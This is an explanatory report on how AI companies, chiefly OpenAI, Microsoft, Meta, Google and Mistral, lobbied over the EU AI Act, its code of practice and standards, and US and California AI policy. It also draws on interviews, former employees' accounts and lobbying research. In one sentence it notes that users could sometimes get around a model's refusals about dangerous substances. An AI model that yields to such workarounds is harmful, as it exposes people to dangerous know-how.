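OpenAI's main concern was that the Act might treat all its general-purpose systems as high-risk. France, which had recently chaired the Council, had proposed exempting developers that forbade high-risk uses. A developer would lose the exemption if it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI objected that this would reward companies for not looking for misuse. It wanted to exempt developers that forbade high-risk uses, checked for misuse periodically and took reasonable steps against it.

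That was a sensible objection to a badly designed clause. It was also in OpenAI's interest, since the company believed its existing precautions would qualify. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, summed up the paper for Perrigo as "trust us to self-regulate". This is a little unfair, because OpenAI's wording would have made the checks a legal condition, though it did not require anyone outside the company to review them.

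The table compares OpenAI's four main requests with the Act that the EU adopted in 2024.

| OpenAI's request | Outcome in the Act |
|---|---|
| Exempt general-purpose systems from high-risk duties if the developer takes precautions against misuse | Replaced by a different scheme: the models are not high-risk by default but have duties of their own |
| Drop a clause that would make systems high-risk if their text could pass for human writing, and rely on disclosure rules instead | Granted, with a duty to mark AI-generated content |
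| Allow safety improvements without a new formal assessment | No general exemption, though changes planned in the first assessment do not need a new one |
| Leave out low-risk tasks in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions | Largely granted, through an exemption for narrow and preparatory tasks |

The "final text" in Perrigo's article was the Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023, not the final law, though the article is sometimes cited as proof that OpenAI shaped that law. Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights was referring to the June 2023 text when she said OpenAI "got what they asked for".

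The timing casts doubt on the paper's influence over the general-purpose rules. In late 2022, after OpenAI had sent the paper, the Council moved in the opposite direction and proposed applying some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). In March 2023 the Parliament's two lead negotiators still wanted to class systems like ChatGPT as high-risk, an idea the Parliament abandoned in the next few months.

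Many others besides OpenAI also tried to influence the Act. BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* set out the joint position of several trade associations. The US government had warned that applying the risk-management duties to every general-purpose developer would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). Legislators also had their own reasons to start again. ChatGPT's popularity surprised them in 2023, as Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) note in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*.

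The exemption for minor tasks in hiring and education more closely matches what OpenAI asked for. Leufer said it "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". But the Act does not copy the wording OpenAI proposed, so it is unclear from the drafts whether officials worked from it.

#### What Altman was saying in public

In May and June 2023, Sam Altman toured world capitals and called for global regulation of AI. Perrigo contrasted this with the private paper. The contrast is weaker than it appears, because OpenAI wrote the paper eight months before Altman testified to the US Senate, and it was about GPT-3, a much weaker model than those he wanted licensed. Altman also objected to the European law publicly. In London that May, he said he had "a lot" of criticisms and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. He soon withdrew the threat.

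Altman's public positions contained a more serious inconsistency. He criticised the Parliament's proposal, which was close to passing, even though it was milder than the licences he had recommended to senators. No legislature had drafted a rule requiring those licences. The Parliament's proposal covered foundation models, its term for powerful models that developers train on large amounts of data and others can adapt. Their developers would have to assess risks, prevent illegal output and disclose copyrighted training material.

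OpenAI told Perrigo that policymakers had asked for the 2022 paper, that the Act had changed substantially since then, and that the company supported the EU's goal of safe AI. If they did ask for it, the paper was less like uninvited pressure, but that doesn't affect whether OpenAI's advice was complete. In March 2023, for example, OpenAI told the Commission that it could adjust its models to refuse requests for information about making dangerous substances. Perrigo pointed out that users could sometimes get around such refusals, which an official writing a safety rule would also have needed to know.

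### The fight over foundation models

The Parliament, the Council and the Commission began negotiating a common text in June 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained several of the companies' papers from the Swedish government. The group campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels and wants the EU to shut large technology companies out of lawmaking, as the EU has done with tobacco companies. The papers are valuable, but the group's account of them is also advocacy.

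Microsoft privately asked governments to "remove references to independent experts" from the rules on foundation models. In May 2023 its president, Brad Smith, had publicly called for the licensing of the most capable models. The two positions are compatible, but the private request would have reduced outside checks on Microsoft, while the public one concerned a licensing agency that did not exist. Google wanted rules only for the most capable foundation models, and only when customers put them to high-risk uses.

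Meta sent a 134-page table with the same layout as the negotiators' working document. It put its suggested wording in the column that the official version used for the agreed text. A government with few staff could have copied a clause into its negotiating position. Campaign groups could seldom match this kind of help, known as a legislative subsidy.

The companies got only some of what they wanted. The final Act does not require developers to involve independent experts in assessing their models. But it does require every developer of general-purpose models to publish a summary of its training data, even though Google, Microsoft and Meta had objected to disclosing copyrighted training material. Microsoft also wanted disclosure rules to cover only images, audio and video, but the Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot.

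Corporate Europe Observatory also counted the meetings on AI that senior Commission officials recorded in 2023. Of the 97 meetings, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with researchers. These figures are good evidence of unequal access, but they do not show whether the meetings influenced policy.

#### Mistral and the three governments

By October 2023 negotiators were discussing a plan with stricter duties for the most capable models. The plan met opposition at a Council working group meeting on 9 November, because France, Germany and Italy now opposed binding rules for foundation models. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) wrote that they did so "under pressure from national AI companies". The Parliament's representatives reportedly left two hours early.

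The three governments then set out their alternative in a joint paper. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that they wanted codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. Fortune (2023) explained that the law would have applied to ChatGPT in high-risk uses but not to GPT-4, the model it ran on.

In Europe, the French start-up Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha had the most to gain. Cédric O, France's digital minister until May 2022, advised Mistral and led its lobbying. He wrote that the Parliament's rules would in practice prohibit European language models, and he helped organise an open letter against them that 150 European companies signed. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the law should regulate applications rather than the underlying models. Microsoft had told the Commission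 much the same in March. Mistral and Microsoft were rivals, but both developed or sold general-purpose models and would have benefited if the duties fell on their customers.

It is well established that Mistral asked for lighter rules and that the French government then fought for them. O's connections may have helped him get the government to listen. But France also wanted a national AI industry for its own reasons, and Italy took the same position without a developer as prominent as Mistral. The French government might have reached its view without O, although perhaps with less detail or urgency.

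The negotiators reached a deal in December after some 36 hours of talks, but the three governments did not get their main request. The Act imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models and adds more for those whose models pose a "systemic risk" (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024, *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*). The additional duties include testing the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents. The Commission can fine companies that break these rules.

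Mistral did benefit from the Act, which excuses openly released models from some of the paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk. Its first models were free to download. The negotiators also left much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice. Corporate Europe Observatory later described the duties as "severely watered down". The Act does include compulsory testing and fines, so the group's November 2023 prediction of an act "with no teeth left" went too far. Two months after the deal, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a small investment in it, which strengthened suspicions that the campaign for a European champion had also served American firms.

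### The code of practice

Developers of general-purpose AI models can follow the code of practice to show that they comply with the Act, but they do not have to sign it. Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission began drafting the code in September 2024, and about 1,000 people took part.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with the German group LobbyControl, found that the Commission invited model developers to separate workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups. The invitees included fifteen American companies, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. About 350 other organisations attended larger meetings, where they submitted questions in advance, voted for the ones they liked and reacted with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant,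 officials said only minor changes were still possible.

The Commission rejected the criticism. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that no one received "structural favouring" and that everyone could take part through the same channels, according to Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. His claim is hard to reconcile with workshops that only developers could attend. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain offered a better defence, calling the arrangement a possible compromise because the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society. Google had the opposite complaint, telling the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers.

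Outside contractors helped run the process by organising meetings and summarising comments. One of them, Wavestone, was also helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. The two campaign groups raised this with the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). A public management specialist whom the groups consulted said such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could still be a political problem.

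#### What changed between drafts

The second draft listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the risks that developers of the most capable models had to assess. Google and Microsoft each asked member states, in identical wording, to move it to a list of optional risks. The experts moved it in the third draft. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the two companies had coordinated. The wording could also have come from a trade association both belonged to, but in either case the governments did not receive two independent opinions.

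The copyright rules also became weaker. Earlier drafts required companies to carry out "copyright due diligence" on data they got from others. The third draft required only "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information", and the final code dropped this duty.

The link between the companies' requests and the changes to the text is stronger for the voluntary code than for the Act, because the companies asked for specific edits and the next draft contained them. The Commission also had a reason to give way. It would have been embarrassed if no major developer signed the code, and both Meta and Google had cast doubt on whether they would. One civil society participant thought officials would offer the companies just enough to get them to sign.

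Another possible cause is that the drafters decided discrimination did not fit the Act's definition of a systemic risk, which concerns dangers specific to the most capable models. The US government also pressed the Commission, but its letter against the code was reported in late April 2025, after the third draft had appeared.

Fortune (2025) reported that some of the legislators who wrote the Act worried that the Commission was weakening it under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration. In a June 2025 opinion article, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few American companies privileged access near the end of the process.

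#### Who signed

The Commission published the final code in July 2025, three weeks before the duties on general-purpose models took effect. According to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty.

| Company | Decision in 2025 | Public position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral | Signed in full | Broadly supportive |
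| Google | Signed in full | Warned that the code and the Act could slow AI in Europe |
| xAI | Signed only the chapter on safety and security | Called the copyright rules an overreach |
| Meta | Refused | Said that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act |

OpenAI says it contributed to the code and endorsed it. Its signature is modest evidence of support for regulation, because the Act binds the company whether or not it signs, and signing simplifies compliance. Meta's refusal to sign was at least consistent with what it had told officials in private, where it called the second draft "regulatory overreach". xAI signed only the safety chapter, distinguishing between safety rules and copyright rules, a difference companies can easily hide when they speak about regulation in general terms.

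The code may also be weaker than the law on one point that companies had lobbied about. Under the Act, developers must record the energy they use to develop a model. Digital Policy Alert's *European Union* reports that in February 2026 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into whether the code lets them avoid this in some circumstances. Google and Meta had opposed environmental reporting in 2023, but the complaint behind the inquiry concerns the Commission's conduct and does not establish that either company asked for an exception.

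### Who writes the technical standards

The Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy and security, but leaves it to technical standards to specify how a company can meet them. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the law. Two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards for AI through a joint committee called JTC21.

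Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) identified 143 members of the committee. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Civil society groups made up 9 per cent. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four members each, and Amazon had two. In three countries that have released similar information, the corporate share of the national committees ranged from 50 per cent in Britain to 58 per cent in the Netherlands.

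Microsoft's direct share of the committee was small, at four of 143 members (less than 3 per cent), but it had other ways to exert influence. Its employees regularly led the German, British and Irish delegations, and it sponsored and hosted a full meeting of the committee in 2024. Consultants do not have to name their clients, and several people told the researchers that apparently independent experts had supported the same point and later turned out to be working for the same large technology companies.

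Companies have a good reason to sit on standards committees, since their engineers know which tests are practical. But these committees used to deal mainly with matters such as machine safety. JTC21, the European committee writing standards for the AI Act, must also decide what counts as adequate protection against discrimination. Engineers who work for the company selling the product have no special authority on that question.

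The evidence here covers only who sat on the committee, not which clauses a company proposed or whether the committee accepted them. Confidentiality rules make that difficult for outsiders to find out. The European Commission replied in *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is a key principle for standards bodies and that participants must follow a code of conduct. The Ombudsman later opened an inquiry into the Commission's oversight, with the letter *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

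### The 2026 delay

The Act's main duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several technology laws. The amended law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. It moved the duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, The National Law Review reported that month.

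Many companies had asked for a delay. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) quotes the trade associations CCIA and DigitalEurope, which both wanted at least 12 months between the publication of standards and the start of the duties. Meta wanted to "pause the implementation and enforcement" of the Act. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked for a two-year pause.

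The law changed in the direction the companies had asked for. But the standards were late, so companies would have had to meet the duties without an agreed way to prove compliance. That was a practical reason for delay, regardless of who put it forward. Companies and consultancies supply more than half the members of the committee that was late, which complicates this argument, though a committee of more than 140 people can be slow without anyone intending it. The Trump administration and some European governments were also pressing for lighter rules.

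Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl started with the Commission's changes and then looked for lobbying papers that matched them. So many organisations lobby on these laws that almost any change will match some paper. A fairer test would start with everything a company requested and count how much it received. For example, Meta did not get the pause of the whole Act that it requested, since the duties on general-purpose models had already applied for a year. The amended law also banned AI systems that produce intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material, so legislators did more than grant the industry's requests.

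The two groups do sometimes acknowledge other causes. For example, they attribute a proposed change to the rules on automated decisions mainly to insurers rather than technology companies.

Their most persuasive example is a request that the industry made repeatedly. Under the Act, a company may decide that its system poses no significant risk even though it is in a high-risk field, but it must register that decision in a public database. In 2023, Microsoft argued against having to notify the authorities in such cases. In 2025, Dot Europe, an association of internet companies, asked the Commission to drop the registration duty, and the Commission proposed deleting the paragraph that imposes it. Because Dot Europe named the article it wanted to change, coincidence is less likely than it would be with a general call for delay. The Commission could still have chosen the paragraph because it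 was looking for paperwork to cut.

Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU*, which collects companies' replies to allegations of this kind, lists no response from Google, Meta or Microsoft. The Commission defended the omnibus as a way to simplify the rules and make European businesses more competitive. The Commission's internal drafts might show how much the lobbying mattered, if they recorded when officials first considered each change and whose proposal they were looking at, but neither the Commission's defence nor the companies' silence shows this.

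## What experts and former employees report

Letters and filings show what a company asked for, but seldom what its staff argued about beforehand or what they wanted to publish and could not. People who were present can describe these things, but they choose what to tell, and some have a grievance against the company.

### An interview study from early 2024

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews about American AI policy in January and February 2024. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former. Five were with academics and other researchers, six with staff of American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with staff of European and British think tanks. They found interviewees through lists of experts, web searches and referrals, and sought a range of political views. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI models.

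In interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, Wei showed each expert a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked what was missing and which entries mattered most in AI. Two members of the team then sorted the transcripts independently, and the other two settled disagreements. The team describes the agreement between the two sorters as very high but gives no figure.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | An example from the interviews |
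|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems officials discuss | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would cost the US an "arms race" with China |
| Advocacy: dealing with policymakers directly | 13 | Salon dinners and private meetings |
| Academic capture: influencing researchers, who then influence officials | 10 | University teams that need a company's computers doing research useful to that company |
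| Information management: controlling what officials learn | 9 | OpenAI publishing less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models |
| Status: officials deferring to people they admire | 7 | Politicians who want to be close to "the cool tech CEO" |
| Media capture: influencing journalists | 7 | Sponsored articles and events held jointly with news outlets |

Wei showed everyone the same list, which makes the counts comparable but may also have prompted some answers. An expert who had never thought about university funding could have named it after seeing it on the list. The counts show in how many interviews experts treated a channel as important, not how often companies use it or how well it works.

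The former congressional staffer, describing agenda-setting, said companies like to fight over technical details, where arguing with them is like arguing with the military about its own statistics. Every figure the company supplies may be right, but the legislator has spent the meeting on a subject the company knows better and may never have reached the political question of how much risk the public should bear. A think-tank executive said that a company that announces its own safety framework sets the agenda for regulation, as later happened with California's SB 53. Wei and colleagues add that this kind of agenda-setting can do good.

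An expert at a technical research organisation said that elected officials feel obliged to meet lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. The expert also thought that industry consensus was "by far the biggest channel of influence". If so, trade associations' joint letters have more influence than the modest evidence they offer justifies.

Interviewees described subtler influence than bribery or censorship. The former staffer said companies can support academics who already agree with them, so they don't need to pay anyone to change sides. This is the academic version of Hall and Deardorff's subsidy, and it can tilt a debate even when every participant is sincere. An AI ethics researcher recalled asking a small group at a conference, all critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share had. That shows how few experts have no industry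 ties, though these people had evidently remained critical.

The former staffer also remembered a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials it had hired. They gave Congress real expertise on cybercrime, mixed with points that suited the exchange. Much company advice on AI is probably a similar mix, and an official who rejected all of it would lose the useful part.

Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy had been captured at that time. The majority feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One argued that AI developers had not yet succeeded commercially, so they had no market position to protect. That argument no longer holds, given OpenAI's revenue since then. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs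 a billion dollars, which is still true for frontier models.

Other parts of the study are also dated. For example, only four experts called donations an important channel in early 2024, before anyone had founded an AI super PAC.

#### What the industry's absence leaves out

The experts had to infer the companies' motives from outside. One policy analyst thought that some companies fully supported putting public safety first. The former staffer suspected that large companies wanted to turn their existing practices into law, so that competitors would have to pay to catch up. Someone on a policy team might have settled which was true in a particular case, for example by describing a proposal the company had dropped and the reason it gave. Staff might have flattered their employers, but Wei and colleagues promised anonymity and could have compared the answers with those of the people being lobbied.

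The study also covered only harmful influence and left out possible benefits to the public, so it cannot show whether the companies' advice did more good than harm.

In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, more than half of American adults and more than half of the AI experts surveyed had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Majorities of both groups also doubted that the government would regulate AI effectively. These questions are broader than whether the companies give good policy advice, since a person can distrust a company and still believe its engineers about how a model works. A survey of legislators' aides about whose memos they use and how often they check them would be a better guide to the value of that advice.

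### OpenAI's former researchers

When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that the company had become so prominent, and reviewed its output from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything that mattered to him. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* quotes the passage. He also wanted to be less biased and thought people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake.

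Brundage knew the publication rules first-hand because he had helped write them. He had a mild motive to stress his independence, since he planned to join or start a non-profit that would depend on it, but he left on good terms and did not accuse OpenAI of suppressing any particular finding. His account is good evidence that review at a famous company narrows what its researchers write about, but it gives no reason to think that the papers OpenAI did publish were wrong.

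A more serious complaint came from OpenAI's economists. Tom Cunningham left the economic research team in September 2025. In December, WIRED cited sources who said that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings on AI's harm to the economy and that at least one other team member had also left. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that Cunningham's farewell message to colleagues described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm". CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025) quotes OpenAI's reply that it had only expanded the team's scope.

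Other outlets made the charge more severe as they repeated it. Gizmodo wrote that the team was "pretty much" working as an advocacy arm, and Futurism, in a summary that CleanTechnica reprinted, wrote that it had become a propaganda operation. Cunningham's quoted words support only the milder claim of a tension.

That milder claim is fairly credible. Cunningham worked on the team, and he was writing to people who could have contradicted him. WIRED had four sources, though they may all have described the same few arguments. WIRED also reported that Chatterji, the chief economist, answered to Lehane. If that is right, the economists had less protection from the lobbyists than Ball's newer team has on paper.

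The later accounts do not identify a study that OpenAI refused to publish, so outsiders cannot compare what the economists found with what the company released. OpenAI's answer does not settle the matter either, because a team can have a wider scope and still withhold unfavorable findings. The team had recently reported that AI saves the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. An official who receives that figure could ask for any estimate the economists had also made of how many jobs AI would eliminate.

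#### Who leaves and who can speak

Former staff are not a fair sample of the people who worked at a company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence and only about 16 remained by that August. He thought the others had given up one by one. His count is a critic's estimate, but if the most worried people leave first, former staff will sound more alarmed than the staff as a whole once did, and those who remain will sound calmer.

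Exit agreements may also skew which former employees speak publicly. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The practice became public because Kokotajlo refused to sign, and OpenAI then dropped it. The silence of people who left in earlier years is therefore not evidence of approval.

### Staff who stayed

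Some of OpenAI's critics still work there. One, safety researcher Cerón Uribe, gave at least $428,000 in 2026 to two super PACs and three candidates favouring stronger regulation, according to the Center for Political Accountability (2026), which tracks corporate political spending. The candidates included Scott Wiener and Alex Bores. He told WIRED that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that held private companies accountable. His view supports working inside a developer, but relies on outside law to make that work effective.

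Few employees can afford gifts of that size, and one donor does not represent a workforce. But Cerón Uribe's sincerity is hard to doubt, because he was spending his own money to oppose Leading the Future, a network that his company's president finances. The network says it supports federal rules and opposes only policies that would stifle innovation.

At a tense meeting in May 2026, other employees pressed Lehane to explain OpenAI's connection to Leading the Future, one of them told the newsletter Transformer. On 1 June OpenAI stated publicly that it did not direct the group and that no outside political group spoke for the company. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher at OpenAI, was pleased that employees could now show the statement to congressional staff.

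Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* contrasts that statement with text messages from Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, a non-profit tied to Leading the Future. Leamer wrote in May that OpenAI was one of four entities that funded his project. He later added that the corporate funders "all have a say" through the two men who run Leading the Future.

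Leading the Future replied that it and its affiliates had never received money from OpenAI, and that those two men made all the decisions. OpenAI said that neither it nor Greg and Anna Brockman had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it. These statements may all be honest. The Brockmans gave $25 million to Leading the Future, which funds Leamer's group, and Leamer may have written "OpenAI" when he meant Greg Brockman, its president. Even so, his messages show that someone inside the operation saw little difference between the company and its president.

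A spending report could not have shown this, because Build American AI does not have to name its donors and no form records who recommended a group's managers. Transformer reports that people in AI policy circles believe Lehane picked Josh Vlasto, one of the two managers. It notes that neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this, though the lack of a denial is weak evidence. OpenAI acknowledges that people setting up the group consulted Lehane, but says he has no role in it now.

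### Anthropic's critics

Some people who share Anthropic's fears about AI have criticized its lobbying. In a 2025 essay on LessWrong, an online forum, the campaigner Mikhail Samin argued that the company had worked to weaken safety bills while presenting itself as the responsible developer. Samin wrote as an outsider, so his essay is not evidence of what Anthropic's staff said to one another. But readers can check part of his argument against the company's 2024 letter on SB 1047, since most of the changes it requested would have made the bill less strict. Anthropic defended its position in the same letter, arguing for liability in place of detailed rules.

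Jack Clark's warning that New York's RAISE Act could hurt smaller companies is harder to defend. Andrew Gounardes, the state senator who sponsored the bill with Bores, told the news site TechCrunch that Clark was mistaken because he had designed it to exclude small companies. The bill's text supports Gounardes, since it covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Clark may have meant companies that pass that threshold but are still much smaller than Google, though a legislator who heard only his warning would probably have thought he meant start-ups.

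### Subpoenas to advocacy groups

In August 2025, while California's legislators were still negotiating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy went to Nathan Calvin's home to serve him with a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, a group with three full-time employees that had worked on the bill. OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk over whether it had abandoned its non-profit mission. Among other things, OpenAI demanded Calvin's private communications about SB 53, according to Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law is*.

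Calvin accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He waited until October, after Governor Newsom had signed the bill, to make his full accusation, because he did not want a quarrel with OpenAI to distract legislators from the bill's merits. He opposed the company on policy, but by waiting he gave up the chance to use the story when it might have won votes.

Jason Kwon wrote for OpenAI that Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and had not fully disclosed its funding, so OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was backing Encode. He called subpoenas a standard way to gather evidence. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only sent comments on harmonising it with other standards, The Decoder reported. Encode refused to hand over documents and replied that Musk did not fund it. Calvin said OpenAI had not responded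 by October.

Both sides agree that OpenAI sent the subpoenas but differ over why. Kwon's explanation is reasonable for the questions about money, since Musk owned a rival developer. It fits the demand for Encode's messages about SB 53 less well, because Encode's accounts would have been a more direct place to look for a hidden donor. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, also received a subpoena. He wrote that he would gladly have told OpenAI that Musk was not paying him, but that the company wanted what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring.

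OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, NBC News found. One of them, the San Francisco Foundation, had criticised the company over its duties as a charity, and reprinted part of the NBC report as *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). A list that broad could come from a wide search for funding from Musk or from a wish to burden opponents. The trial did not settle which, because the jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 for being filed too late, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets dismissed*.

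Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. He agreed that Musk was "out to get us" but urged the company to fight him with public evidence and to engage constructively on bills such as SB 53. Helen Toner, a former board member who had tried to remove Sam Altman, accused the policy staff of dishonesty and intimidation. Achiam is the more persuasive critic because he had little to gain from speaking out. Neither claimed to know why the lawyers wrote the demands as they did. Calvin praised some of OpenAI's safety research and said that many of its employees cared about doing good.

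X, Musk's social media company and now part of xAI, went further. In 2023 it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had published critical research on hate speech on the platform. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024 and wrote that it was about punishing the group for its speech. Encode has no such ruling in its favour. The X case did not concern AI regulation, but it shows that a lawsuit can burden a small group of critics even when the company loses.

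### Coalitions with an unnamed sponsor

OpenAI's work on children's safety in California was public at first. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026) reported that in January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, announced that they would merge their competing ballot measures on chatbots. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill the year before, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, the committee behind the new measure, included OpenAI in its full name, as listed on OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a state form.

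In March the coalition emailed children's groups asking them to support proposals such as age checks and limits on advertising. *Le groupe qui milite en faveur de l'obligation de vérification de l'âge*, which summarises a San Francisco Standard investigation, reports that many of the emails did not make clear that OpenAI was funding the coalition. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily* reported that the coalition's website did not mention the company either. Some leaders learned of the funding only after the coalition's public launch, and at least two members then left. One leader, whom the Standard did not name, stopped short of calling the emails lies but found them "pretty misleading".

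Several outlets repeated the Standard's findings, so their reports are not independent evidence. Headlines that called the funding secret went too far, since the January announcement and the state form had disclosed it. But a charity director who receives an email about child safety has no reason to look up campaign filings first. Josh Golin of FairPlay declined to join once he discovered OpenAI's involvement, and said he did not want the company writing its own rules, according to Futurism's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*.

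In reply, coalition members and an OpenAI executive told the Standard that they were fighting for the country's strongest law on children and AI. Their answer supports the proposals but does not explain the emails.

Legislators give weight to a children's charity partly because it has no commercial interest in chatbots. If the charity signed without knowing who had organised the campaign, its support is weaker evidence of independent judgement than it appears. OpenAI also had a large interest in the details. In March the Electronic Privacy Information Center and other groups asked the company to withdraw the ballot measure, arguing that its protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue (EPIC (2026)). By then, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospital stays that they linked to ChatGPT.

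Meta has faced a similar complaint. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Meta was helping to fund the Digital Childhood Alliance, which campaigns for laws requiring app stores to check users' ages. Such laws would make Apple and Google responsible for checks that Instagram might otherwise have to do. The alliance's arguments may be sound, but a legislator who did not know about the funding could have thought the campaign came from parents rather than from one side of a commercial dispute.

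OpenAI handled a later gift differently. In November 2026, in *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*, it pledged $2 million for an international network of researchers studying AI and children. The research teams will keep control of their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive results, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*. Those terms address the complaint that sources made about OpenAI's own economists, but a team that hopes for a second grant may still choose its questions with the donor in mind.

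## What studies of lobbying in other industries have measured

Hardly anyone has measured what AI lobbying achieves, partly because the industry is new. But the effects of lobbying are hard to isolate in any industry. Companies lobby hardest when a decision matters most to them, and they give money to politicians who already agree with them. A firm that gets its way might have done so without lobbying, and a firm that loses might have avoided a worse outcome by lobbying. Researchers studying older industries have partly solved this problem by running experiments or by studying events that changed a lobbyist's situation for unrelated reasons.

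### Contacts and expertise

A company that hires a former Senate aide as a lobbyist may want the aide's knowledge of tax law or the aide's access to the senator. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, separated these motives by looking at what happened when the senator left office. The aide would still know as much about tax law but would no longer have that connection to a sitting senator.

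"Revolving Door Lobbyists", a 2012 paper by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, matched the reports that American lobbying firms filed from 1998 to 2008 with records of who had worked for whom in Congress. The former senators of 88 lobbyists left office in that period. These lobbyists' revenue fell by 24 per cent compared with that of lobbyists whose former employers, from the same party and chamber, stayed in office. For a typical lobbyist, the contracts they worked on were worth about $182,000 a year less. Revenue dropped within six months of the senator's departure, with no sign of a decline beforehand, and was still about 20 per cent lower three years later.

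The loss depended heavily on the politician's power. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that a lobbyist's revenue fell by 36 per cent when the departing senator had sat on the Finance Committee, and by 35 per cent when a departing member of the House had sat on its tax-writing committee. Revenue did not measurably change when the politician had not sat on any of the main tax and spending committees.

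These results cover only former congressional staff who worked at outside lobbying firms. The researchers left out companies' own lobbyists because filings do not show how much each of them earns or contributes. The study also measures what clients paid for, not whether they got better laws in return. The results also have an innocent explanation, which is that a former aide knows which arguments will interest a particular senator and which will waste time, and that knowledge also loses its value when the senator leaves.

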